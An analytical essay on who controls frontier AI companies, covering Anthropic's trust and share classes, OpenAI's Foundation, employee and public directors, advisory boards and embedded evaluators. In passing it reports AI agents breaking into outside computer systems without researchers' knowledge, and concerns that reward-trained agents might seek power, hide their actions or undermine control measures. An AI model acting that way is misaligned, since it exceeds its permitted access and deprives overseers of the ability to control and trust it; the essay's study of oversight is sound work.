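The board then had seven seats. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell (the last inferred by elimination), and its fourth seat was empty. Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

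The trust therefore controlled four of the seven seats but had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had voted against the other three, Amodei's side would have won, because the company's certificate of incorporation gave the chief executive the casting vote in a tie. If the trust had filled its fourth seat with a director who agreed with its other three, Amodei's side would have lost 4–3.

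Amodei could use the casting vote only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He presumably could not have used it on a motion to dismiss him, although a tied motion would normally fail anyway. The directors may never have split this way. Even so, a body that exists to hold a majority of the board had gone about five months without one. Finding a good director takes time, but the trustees could have shortened the delay by keeping a list of candidates.

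### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
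| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and generally has no other votes | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None |

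The Class F share is the largest change to who controls the company. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody could outvote Dario Amodei and the six other members of Founder LLC. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can settle any general vote. The founders also have ordinary votes from their Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million of these for each founder, about 1.7 billion in total.

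Founders with super-voting shares, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, lose votes when they sell their stock. Anthropic's founders can sell theirs without reducing Class F's voting power. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that their voting rights do not depend on their economic stake and that the company cannot dilute those rights by issuing more shares. Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote there, regardless of the size of their stake.

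Before the listing, holders of common shares elected two directors and investors elected one. The four founders, with their 50.1%, now decide all three seats, so investors can no longer put anyone on the board against the founders' wishes. The founders can also decide votes on shareholder proposals, including any for better oversight of AI like those at Alphabet and Meta.

Anthropic justified the arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that its decisions might conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and that the structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. These are sensible reasons for keeping control away from investors, but they fit poorly with Anthropic's argument for the trust, that the people who choose directors should have no financial stake.

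Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion shortly after the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with more than $4 billion. They may care about the mission far more than the money, but investors and the public have to take this on trust.

### Who controls the seventh seat

News reports differ on the trust's share of the new board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and the founders effectively control the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of Associated Press reporting, gives the trust only three seats outright. It reports that the trust nominates a seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating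 committee to appoint or remove that director. The founders were expected to control the committee, which includes Daniela Amodei.

The prospectus describes the directors elected through Class T as a majority of the seven-member board, which means four seats. But according to its cover page, the trust only "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, so there could also be a consent requirement. Both reports could therefore be right if NPR counted the seats assigned to the trust and the Associated Press added a condition on one of them.

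In a dispute, the trust could replace three directors at will, and the founders could vote to replace another three. The seventh director would decide the outcome, and the condition would prevent the trust from removing that person without the committee's agreement. Such a director might be acceptable to both sides and therefore fairly independent of each. But the trust could no longer count on a majority that would hold back a dangerous model against the founders' wishes.

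The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either, as NDTV Profit explains in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do so, and at least four of the seven directors would have to vote for dismissal if all took part. This indirect process has some advantages, since trustees probably know less than directors about a chief executive's work, but it also gives the founders time to respond, perhaps by trying to get rid of the trust.

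### Who could dissolve the trust

Anthropic's 2023 design already let very large majorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats. Normally, a change would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that people rarely get such a design right the first time.

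After the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, according to the NPR story. If this rule has replaced the earlier one, outside investors can no longer abolish the trust by themselves, and any one co-founder can block its dissolution.

The shareholder vote is harder to assess, because it depends on which shares count:

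- If the Class F share counts, its 50.1% is enough. Seven people could dissolve the trust without anyone else's support.
- If only Class A shares count, the founders need a lot of help. Their stakes were worth at least $140 billion in total, and employees held an estimated $232 billion. Together that is about a quarter of the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. Their share of the votes would be somewhat larger, since Class N shares have none.
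- If employees also vote through Class E, the result depends on how many votes that class carries.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard scholar who criticised stakeholder governance with Bebchuk, made a similar point to NPR. If there were a disagreement over whether to delay an advanced model for a few months of extra tests, he said, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Both descriptions suggest that the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, and that Class E gives employees a say in that decision.

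Employees would have a financial reason to join such an alliance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so if the $232 billion estimate leaves out the founders, their average holding was worth about $44 million. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee roughly $4 million. Most employees presumably own less than that average, and they could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Many probably joined Anthropic because of its views on safety and might side with the trustees. But a body that is supposed to be independent of financial interests should not need the support of people with so much money at stake.

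Anthropic has a reasonable answer to Tallarita. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue their own aims, so someone needs to be able to correct this. The prospectus describes its provisions for a future without the Class T stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that stock.

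Anthropic gave the power to correct the trustees to its seven founders, the people the trustees are most likely to have to restrain. Two of the founders are the chief executive and the president. Requiring all seven to agree makes a hasty decision less likely, but they have worked together for years and may well agree in a crisis. The trustees might also avoid a confrontation if they expected to lose it. A court or public official with the power to replace failing trustees would have been safer, though probably slower.

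This weakness may matter less over time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. For now, the trust seems best able to influence the company when at least one founder agrees with it, because that founder could block the trust's dissolution.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days. The nonprofit's successor, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's directors. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

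The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. As of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the Group. Suppose the other two, Zico Kolter and Christiano, thought the Group's board had ignored a serious safety problem and wanted to replace some of its members. Six votes make a majority at the Foundation, so they would need four more, all from directors of the Group. At Anthropic, three trustees could act without asking any director to vote against a colleague.

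People who sit on both boards at least receive the Group's information first hand, but they would also have to judge their own decisions.

The Foundation has a financial stake too. At its original holding of about 26%, every $100 billion added to the Group's value would increase the Foundation's assets by about $26 billion. The Foundation is a charity, so its directors cannot keep this money, but they could reasonably want more of it for medical research or other good causes, and delaying a model might leave them with less. By the argument Anthropic made in 2023, the Foundation is therefore not an ideal body to choose directors.

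### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the terms on which she would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company that contains many similar terms.

| Subject | What the terms require |
|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and also has the power to remove them |
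| Safety and security decisions | The Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the Foundation and can halt a release |
| The committee's chair | The chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, attends the Group's meetings as an observer and receives its directors' information |
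| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the Group's board |
| Access | The Group gives the Foundation access to its research, models and staff |
| Notice | OpenAI gives advance notice of significant changes to its governance |
| Commitments to California | OpenAI stays in the state and continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others |

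The wording on directors is consistent with Not For Private Gain's reading that someone other than the Foundation may be able to remove them. If other shareholders removed a director, the Foundation alone would choose the replacement, so those shareholders could not install someone they preferred. Repeated removals might still discourage the Foundation from choosing directors the shareholders dislike.

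OpenAI Group's directors must disregard shareholders' returns entirely when they decide a question of safety or security. In the example of the dangerous release, they could not treat the $2 billion profit as a reason to go ahead. This rule goes further than the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Anthropic's directors have the balancing duty but no such rule.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a question of safety or security, which the Group's directors will usually decide themselves. Whether to test a finished model for another two months clearly qualifies. How many people to hire for safety testing next year might look like a budget decision, in which directors may consider profits, though it could affect safety just as much. Even on safety questions, where they may not consider profits, directors could argue that a quick release serves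 OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

It may also be hard to enforce. Shareholders can sue directors, but they have little reason to complain that a board cared too much about profit. The attorneys general have more reason to act, and they can enforce promises that a company might otherwise quietly abandon. But they would need to learn about the decision, and they could not tell from advance notice of governance changes why directors had approved a particular model. Both are elected, have many other responsibilities, and may be succeeded by people less interested in OpenAI.

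The requirement for separate directors is much easier to check. Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board until Christiano's appointment in September 2026, which brought OpenAI to the minimum of two about a month before the deadline. The appointment added expertise in AI safety, but it left the Group's directors with nine of the Foundation's eleven votes. The attorneys general could have required a majority of separate directors, which would have let the Foundation replace the Group's board without the consent of anyone on it.

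## The case for seats for academics, civil society and employees

The main terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general reserve no board seats for staff, universities or civil society groups, and Anthropic's trustees can also choose whomever they like as directors. Supporters of seats for these groups want the board to include some of the people AI affects, or some of those who understand it best.

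### Bearing the risk and understanding it

One argument for external seats is that it is fair to give people some say in decisions that could badly harm them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes this case for employees, who in her view live under a private government at work. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) quotes her conclusion that there is "no adequate substitute for recognizing workers' voice in their government". The argument seems to apply even more strongly to the public, since employees who dislike how a company behaves can at least resign, while the public cannot opt out of the consequences of an AI accident. However, the public already has a government that can regulate the company.

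Another argument is that these directors would depend less on managers, who supply most of a board's information. A director who has run safety tests on AI models can ask for a particular result and notice if it is missing, while a banker might not know that the test exists. Employees know how the company really works, including whether it cut any tests short to meet a deadline.

These arguments support appointing different people. A specialist in AI safety bears no more of the risk than a bus driver, who probably can't tell whether a company has tested a model properly. If the aim is to add knowledge, it may not matter much who appoints the director, as long as they choose somebody competent. But if the aim is to represent the people at risk, those people need to choose the director themselves, because the company could otherwise pick someone who never challenges it.

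Few companies offer external seats voluntarily, which is odd if the seats improve decisions. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1979 that companies' failure to adopt employee representation voluntarily shows that it does not make them more valuable overall. Jäger and his co-authors describe several replies. One is that employers may refuse to give up power even when the company and its staff would gain in total. Another is that a company may hesitate to go first, although everyone would be better off if all companies did it together. The second reply fits AI companies well, because a company with several cautious outsiders on its board might fall behind rivals without them. This suggests that external seats would have to come from a law covering every large AI company.

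### Directors who represent the public

The United States has tried putting public directors on the board of a private company. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a satellite network. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the part of the founding law about the company's structure, let the President appoint three of the fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. Communications companies chose six, and the remaining shareholders chose six. *Public Law 91-3* later changed the rules for electing directors but kept the three presidential seats, with three-year terms.

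The three public directors could not block anything the other twelve directors wanted, but they could decide the outcome if the communications companies and the other shareholders disagreed. Public directors would not have this influence at a company like Meta, where one founder has most of the votes.

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed public directors for large companies in his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*. He thought fines and lawsuits often failed to change what happened inside a company. General public directors would sit on the boards of the largest companies and listen to concerns from inside and outside. A company that kept breaking the law, or that worked with a particular hazard, would also get a special public director with the expertise and power to investigate that problem. An AI company whose models had broken into other organisations'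 computers would be a natural candidate for a special director who understood computer security.

In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman proposed that the federal government charter the largest companies and give each a board of nine full-time directors from outside management. Each director would be responsible for one subject, such as employee welfare, consumer protection or compliance with the law. Shareholders would still elect all nine.

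This plan guarantees that at least one director has the time to study a subject and is responsible for doing so, which most boards still can't offer. But it gives the affected group no say. Shareholders would probably vote out a director for consumer protection who cost them a lot of money, as Bebchuk and Tallarita would predict.

### Directors whom employees elect

Codetermination is a legal system in which employees elect some members of a company's board. In Germany, where it is best established, large companies have two boards. An executive board manages the company. A supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay, and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Employee representatives sit on the supervisory board with the same rights as the shareholders' representatives.

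How many seats employees get depends mainly on the company's size:

- In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, they elect a third of the supervisory board.
- In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break a tie.
- In coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000, they elect half and shareholders have no casting vote.

Employees can also elect a works council, a separate body that deals with daily matters such as working hours and dismissals. Many employee directors also sit on the works council.

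In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first proposed in 2018, would require employees to elect at least 40% of a large company's directors. According to Warren's Senate office (2024), it would cover companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which would need a federal charter obliging directors to consider employees and customers as well as shareholders. LegiList's *Accountable Capitalism Act*, a summary of the bill, adds that a new federal office would grant the charters and that directors could sell their company's shares only at certain times. Another 2018 bill, the Reward Work Act, would give employees a third of the board seats at every listed company.

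Neither bill has become law. Warren introduced the *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) in the U.S. Senate on 11 December 2024, about three weeks before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed. State legislatures probably could not require employee directors instead. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a progressive think tank, argued that although states control most company law, such a requirement would get entangled with federal labor law and so needs a federal statute.

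Warren's bill would have very different effects on the boards of the main AI companies. Meta has twelve seats, so employees would elect five and Mark Zuckerberg could fill the other seven. If the five employee directors voted together, they would need two of Zuckerberg's directors to overrule him. At the moment, seven directors would have to vote against the person who can replace them, so the bill would make a successful challenge much more plausible.

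Employees would need four of SpaceX's eight seats, because two fifths of eight is 3.2. But holders of the Class B shares already have the right to elect five directors. The company could expand its board to ten, with six directors elected by Class B holders and four by employees. Elon Musk would then keep his majority, but the other shareholders would have no seat to help fill. Anthropic's employees would elect three of seven directors. The trust elects a majority, so the employees would presumably take all three seats that the founders now control.

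### Proposals for AI companies since 2023

OpenAI's restructuring gave civil society groups an unusual chance to influence the governance of an AI company, because state officials had to decide whether to object. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition mostly of Californian nonprofits and foundations, urged the state's attorney general to protect the charity's assets and ensure that people independent of the company controlled them. Not For Private Gain, whose supporters included academics and former OpenAI employees, focused on keeping the nonprofit in legal control of the company.

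These demands would have changed who oversaw OpenAI's mission, but a well-funded independent charity would not necessarily have any say over whether a model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to advise on its nonprofit's work, with members including the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. The commission had no vote on the nonprofit's board or the company's. Proposals to listed companies have also been modest. Even the Amazon proposal for an advisory council on AI and workers would not have given anyone a vote on the board.

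The four questions about a board seat show how much these arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Who selects the person | Vote | Information | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat's public directors | The President, with the Senate's consent | 3 of 15 | Same as other directors | The President can choose someone else after three years |
| Stone's public directors | Public authorities have a leading part | Yes | Special directors could also investigate inside the company | Stone did not want them to depend on shareholders |
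| The directors in Nader, Green and Seligman's plan | Shareholders | All 9 | Full-time work on an assigned subject | Shareholders |
| Germany's employee directors | Employees | A third or half of the board | Same as shareholders' directors | Employees, at the next election |
| Employee directors under Warren's bill | Employees | At least 40% of the board | Presumably the same as other directors | Presumably employees |
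| OpenAI's 2025 commission | OpenAI | None | Whatever OpenAI shared | OpenAI |

The last column leaves out an important risk for employee directors, which is dismissal from their jobs. Most of Germany's employee directors have to work for the company, so losing the job can also end the directorship. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a chief executive with no power over an employee's board seat could still have power over the employee's job. An American law would need to protect employee directors from dismissal.

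### What happened when German companies stopped having employee directors

Many claims about codetermination rest on comparisons between companies that also differ in other ways. A German reform in August 1994 accidentally made a better test possible. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The reform abolished this rule for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. A company that incorporated on 9 August therefore had to have employee directors, while one that incorporated a day later could not have them unless it grew past 500 employees.

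In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies incorporated in the two years before the reform with those incorporated in the two years after. They found no sign that owners had rushed or delayed incorporation to get the rules they preferred, so the two groups should have been similar in most other respects.

One difference remained, since the companies under the old rule were also slightly older. The researchers dealt with this by making the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed:

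Effect of employee directors = (older stock corporations − newer stock corporations) − (older limited companies − newer limited companies)

For example, if wages were 3% higher in the older stock corporations but also 2% higher in the older limited companies, only 1% would count as the effect of employee directors.

The effect on wages was very small. Estimates of the extra pay that comes from working at a particular company, after allowing for differences between workers, ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%. None was clearly different from zero, and the simpler comparisons ruled out effects above 4%. Employees also did not get a larger share of the company's income or stay noticeably longer in their jobs.

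The study found that companies with employee directors had, if anything, more buildings and equipment per worker. Opponents of codetermination had predicted that investors would put less money into these companies, because employees would use their power to take the returns. Each worker also produced an estimated 2% to 8% more. The study found no effect on profits, although it had no data on dividends or on what the companies were worth.

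Research elsewhere has mostly reached similar conclusions. Finland introduced employee directors at companies with at least 150 staff in 1991. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer estimate a wage effect there of 1.6%, again too small to distinguish from zero, and report that fewer people lost their jobs involuntarily. They also compared countries before and after ten major reforms and found no clear effect on growth, productivity or wages, though these estimates were less precise. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a summary of the field, mentions recent French research with similar results. The French evidence is useful because industrial relations are much more hostile in France than in Germany.

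This is good evidence that giving employees a third of the seats does not ruin a company, but it is less informative about an AI company. Fewer than a tenth of the German companies in the study had more than 500 employees. Anthropic has well over 2,000, and a German company of that size would have to give employees half the seats on its supervisory board. The evidence on that larger share is weaker and more mixed. An older study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that German companies where employees held half the seats had lower stock market values than those where they held a third. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer doubt that the effect is so large, because companies would then have tried to stay below the threshold of 2,000 employees, and several studies found that they did not.

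None of this research measured whether employee directors prevent dangerous products. Even the evidence on health and safety at work, probably the closest comparison, is sparse.

### How much influence employee directors have

Employee directors may have little power, which Jäger and his colleagues think is one likely reason that giving them a third of the seats changes so little. Shareholders can outvote employees in nearly every system. German supervisory boards also don't set most wages directly, and many of their decisions are unanimous. Unanimity could mean that the two sides negotiate before each meeting, or that employee directors see no point in voting against a decision they can't stop.

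Surveys suggest that employee directors mainly influence working conditions. In Finland, about 30% of employee directors said they could improve working conditions, 15% thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect the company's strategy. Swedish managing directors described employee representatives as completely inactive when the board discussed strategy. Many representatives complained that managers had already decided strategic questions before raising them with the representatives.

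Releasing an AI model is a strategic decision, so the Finnish figure of 5% is a reason to doubt that employee directors would stop a dangerous release. But the figure comes from companies where employees may have cared far more about shifts and pay than about products. AI researchers often have strong opinions about what their company releases, and a director they elected would have good reason to raise the subject. No large AI company has tried employee directors, so it is hard to know how much difference the researchers' interest would make.

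Employee directors may be more useful for the information they exchange. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* concludes that codetermination mostly provides "amicable venues" for employers and workers to share information and views. Jäger and Schoefer report that Finnish companies negotiate the form of involvement with their employees and often settle on one with less formal power. This seems to have increased productivity and kept people in their jobs. At an AI company, an employee director with only one vote could still tell the board about a rushed safety test before it approved a release.

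American AI companies lack some of the institutions that make employee board seats work in Europe, and would have to build much of this support from nothing. European unions organise elections, supply candidates, train the winners and handle pay disputes, which leaves employee directors free to cooperate with managers. Federal labor law would also make it harder to create a staff committee alongside the board, because it restricts committees that employers set up or support, even when employees want them.

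### Outside advisers without a vote

Technology companies have usually preferred advisory bodies to board seats for outsiders. A company can get expertise from an advisory body without giving up control, but such bodies have a poor record when their advice becomes inconvenient.

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. It had eight members, from universities, business and public policy, and planned four meetings that year. Thousands of Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

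Google had chosen every member of the council itself, and no outside group felt obliged to defend the choice. The council also had no protection from Google, which had created it. If the council had survived, its members could have criticised a product but not delayed it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had more success with its AI ethics board. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. Three years later the board voted 8–4 against a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members of the ethics board resigned in June 2022, and Axon paused the project.

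The earlier success shows that advice can work when a chief executive is willing to take it. In 2022 the ethics board had expertise, a clear position and a majority, but no power to bind the company. Its members' most effective option was to resign, which they could do only once, and the company then faced its next difficult decision without most of its critics.

Meta's Oversight Board, which is separate from the company's board of directors, has more power than Google's council had. It reviews decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on whether to remove or restore a post. Meta pays for it through a trust, which makes it harder to shut down in a dispute than Google's council was.

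But the Oversight Board can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies, and it depends on the company for information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed several of its rules on speech, and the Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily. The board's binding decisions cover individual posts, which leaves control of the product with the people who designed it. It also has no authority over which AI models Meta builds or releases.

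### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gives a safety researcher more authority than any of these advisers had. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding the answers people prefer. OpenAI had earlier appointed another AI researcher, Zico Kolter, and called him "an invaluable technical director".

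According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano has a vote only on the Foundation's board and safety committee, although Axios reported that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. As an observer at OpenAI Group, the commercial company, he can learn what it plans and try to persuade its directors, but he can't vote against a plan.

The Foundation's existing directors, nearly all of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board, selected him and presumably could also remove him or decline to keep him on. OpenAI still deserves some credit for choosing a critic. In its announcement, it called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

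Christiano (2026) challenged some of them almost immediately. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow. His estimates imply an average risk of almost 6% a year in the second and third years, if such a loss of control has not already happened.

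His reasoning starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of its own research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improved AI system would be a better researcher and would improve the next one faster. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power or hide what they had done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, linked the appointment to cases in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

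Despite these beliefs, Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and because its safety committee needed expertise. He wrote that companies could slow development where necessary, publish evidence about risks, and work toward shared standards without waiting for governments. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

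Christiano told people in advance not to treat his presence as proof of anything. This addresses a common worry about expert appointments, that the company borrows the expert's reputation. It also means that his resignation would attract attention, which gives him some influence beyond his vote, although he, like the members of Axon's ethics board, could resign only once.

### Conflicts of interest and confidentiality

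Christiano kept his post as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to withdraw from the center's work on anything related to OpenAI and from all its model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The rule is sensible, since a director of one company should not help the government test that company or its rivals, but it deprives the government's evaluations of one of the most experienced people in the field.

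AI safety experts without some tie to the industry are hard to find. Academics may depend on a company for computing power or research funding, and many have worked at one. Employees have a more obvious conflict because they own shares. An Anthropic employee with millions of dollars in shares is an awkward representative for people who would bear the risk of a release and get none of the profit.

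These conflicts justify careful rules, but ordinary directors have conflicts too. Antonio Gracias, for example, sits on SpaceX's board despite his firm's large leasing deals with xAI. A company could require external directors to disclose their funding and leave the room for certain decisions, as other directors often do. It could also choose several experts with different ties, so that no single conflict affected all of them. It might be reasonable to require an employee director to sell most of their shares, although few employees would then volunteer.

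Companies also worry that an outsider would reveal secrets. An AI company's directors may see details of unreleased models or security weaknesses, and a leak could be dangerous. But an academic or trade unionist who joins the board has the same legal duty to protect confidential information as any other director. Germany has had employee directors since the early 1950s, and they do not seem to have discouraged investment, as frequent leaks probably would have.

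However, directors who must keep board discussions confidential will find it difficult to represent anyone. A director nominated by environmental groups could not tell those groups how the board had discussed a new data centre, so they would struggle to judge whether their nominee did a good job. The board could agree to publish certain votes, or to let directors say publicly that they opposed a release, without revealing technical details. This would help outsiders far more than a list of the directors' qualifications, and a company could easily write it into the terms of an external seat.

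### Token appointments and business experience

A single outsider on a board of nine can improve a company's image without changing any of its decisions. The Finnish and Swedish surveys suggest that even several employee directors can attend discussions of strategy without having much influence. More seats would help, but the owners of an AI company will resist giving up a majority, and no law currently requires them to.

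Outsiders could still do a lot with a minority of seats if they had a few powers that didn't depend on winning a vote. They might have the right to hire a technical adviser at the company's expense, speak to safety staff without managers present, and put a question on the agenda. These powers would also make it harder for managers to make a decision before bringing it to the board, which many European employee directors complain about. A company that offers an external seat but refuses all such powers probably wants the seat mainly for show.

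Others object that academics, campaigners and employees do not understand business, and managers may find it easy to mislead someone without experience. This would be a serious problem if such directors filled the whole board. If they held a third of the seats, they could rely on colleagues who know finance, just as the bankers on OpenAI's board can rely on a researcher to explain a safety test. Germany's unions also train employee directors. Sweden's experience should reassure companies, since 76% of corporate directors there had positive views of codetermination and only 5% had negative ones.

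Lack of experience could matter more in a crisis, when a board has to decide within hours and has no time to teach inexperienced directors. A university professor with teaching commitments might not be available. Stone and Nader both wanted some directors to spend much more time on the job than directors usually do. For outsiders, that time seems at least as important as business experience, and an AI company could afford to pay for it.

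### Who may speak for the public

Bebchuk and Tallarita's doubts about how customers would elect a director apply even more strongly to the public, because an accident could also harm billions of people outside the company's home country. If OpenAI offered civil society one seat, a children's charity, a privacy group and an organisation worried about human extinction could each reasonably claim it, and they might disagree about almost every model.

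Letting the company choose among them would solve the practical problem but defeat much of the purpose, as Google found with its council. A coalition of organisations could nominate someone instead. That person would be independent of the company but would represent the organisations that took part, many of which depend on a few large donors and have never asked the public what it thinks about AI.

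Comsat's arrangement has a better claim to legitimacy because voters elect both the President, who nominates the directors, and the senators, who must approve them. But it also gives politicians influence over a private company. A president who opposed any limits on AI would presumably appoint directors who agreed, and one who wanted favors from the company might use the seats to get them. Staggered terms and candidates from a nonpartisan panel would reduce this risk but not remove it. A government that people trusted to choose good public directors could also write rules for AI companies, and those rules would apply even if the directors were outvoted.

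Experts can justify a board seat by what they know, without being elected or claiming to speak for the public. Christiano's case for his own appointment, for example, rests on his knowledge of AI. But someone who claims a seat on behalf of the people at risk has to show that those people had some part in the choice, and so far employee elections are the only widely used way to do that.

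## The case for oversight from outside the company

Governments keep aircraft safe by setting standards, sending inspectors and refusing to certify unsafe planes, not by putting someone on the manufacturer's board. Some people would treat AI companies the same way, and think that who gets a board seat is the wrong thing to argue about.

Advocates of outside oversight object to relying on boards even when the directors are good. An expert who joins a board still works part-time, relies on managers for information and owes loyalty to the company. An outside inspector can study one subject full time and examine the evidence directly, and may be free to publish the results.

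Outside evaluators can spend far more time on a single safety question than a board can. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of the AI safety organisation's staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. At 40 hours a week each, they would spend about 4,000 hours studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Nine directors who met for eight full days a year would spend a total of 576 hours on everything the company does.

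Outside oversight can come from evaluators, who test a company's models and safeguards; auditors, who check whether a company follows a standard or its own promises; or regulators, who can give orders under the law. People often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably. Normally, only regulators can stop a company from doing what it wants.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give such evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it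 trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable to the public, but that some of the relevant information could help criminals or competitors. It argues that embedding evaluators in the company helps, because they can study that information in private and publish their conclusions.

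In October Anthropic brought in six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. These include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information.

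Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Model architecture is normally off limits because evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR does for OpenAI. METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

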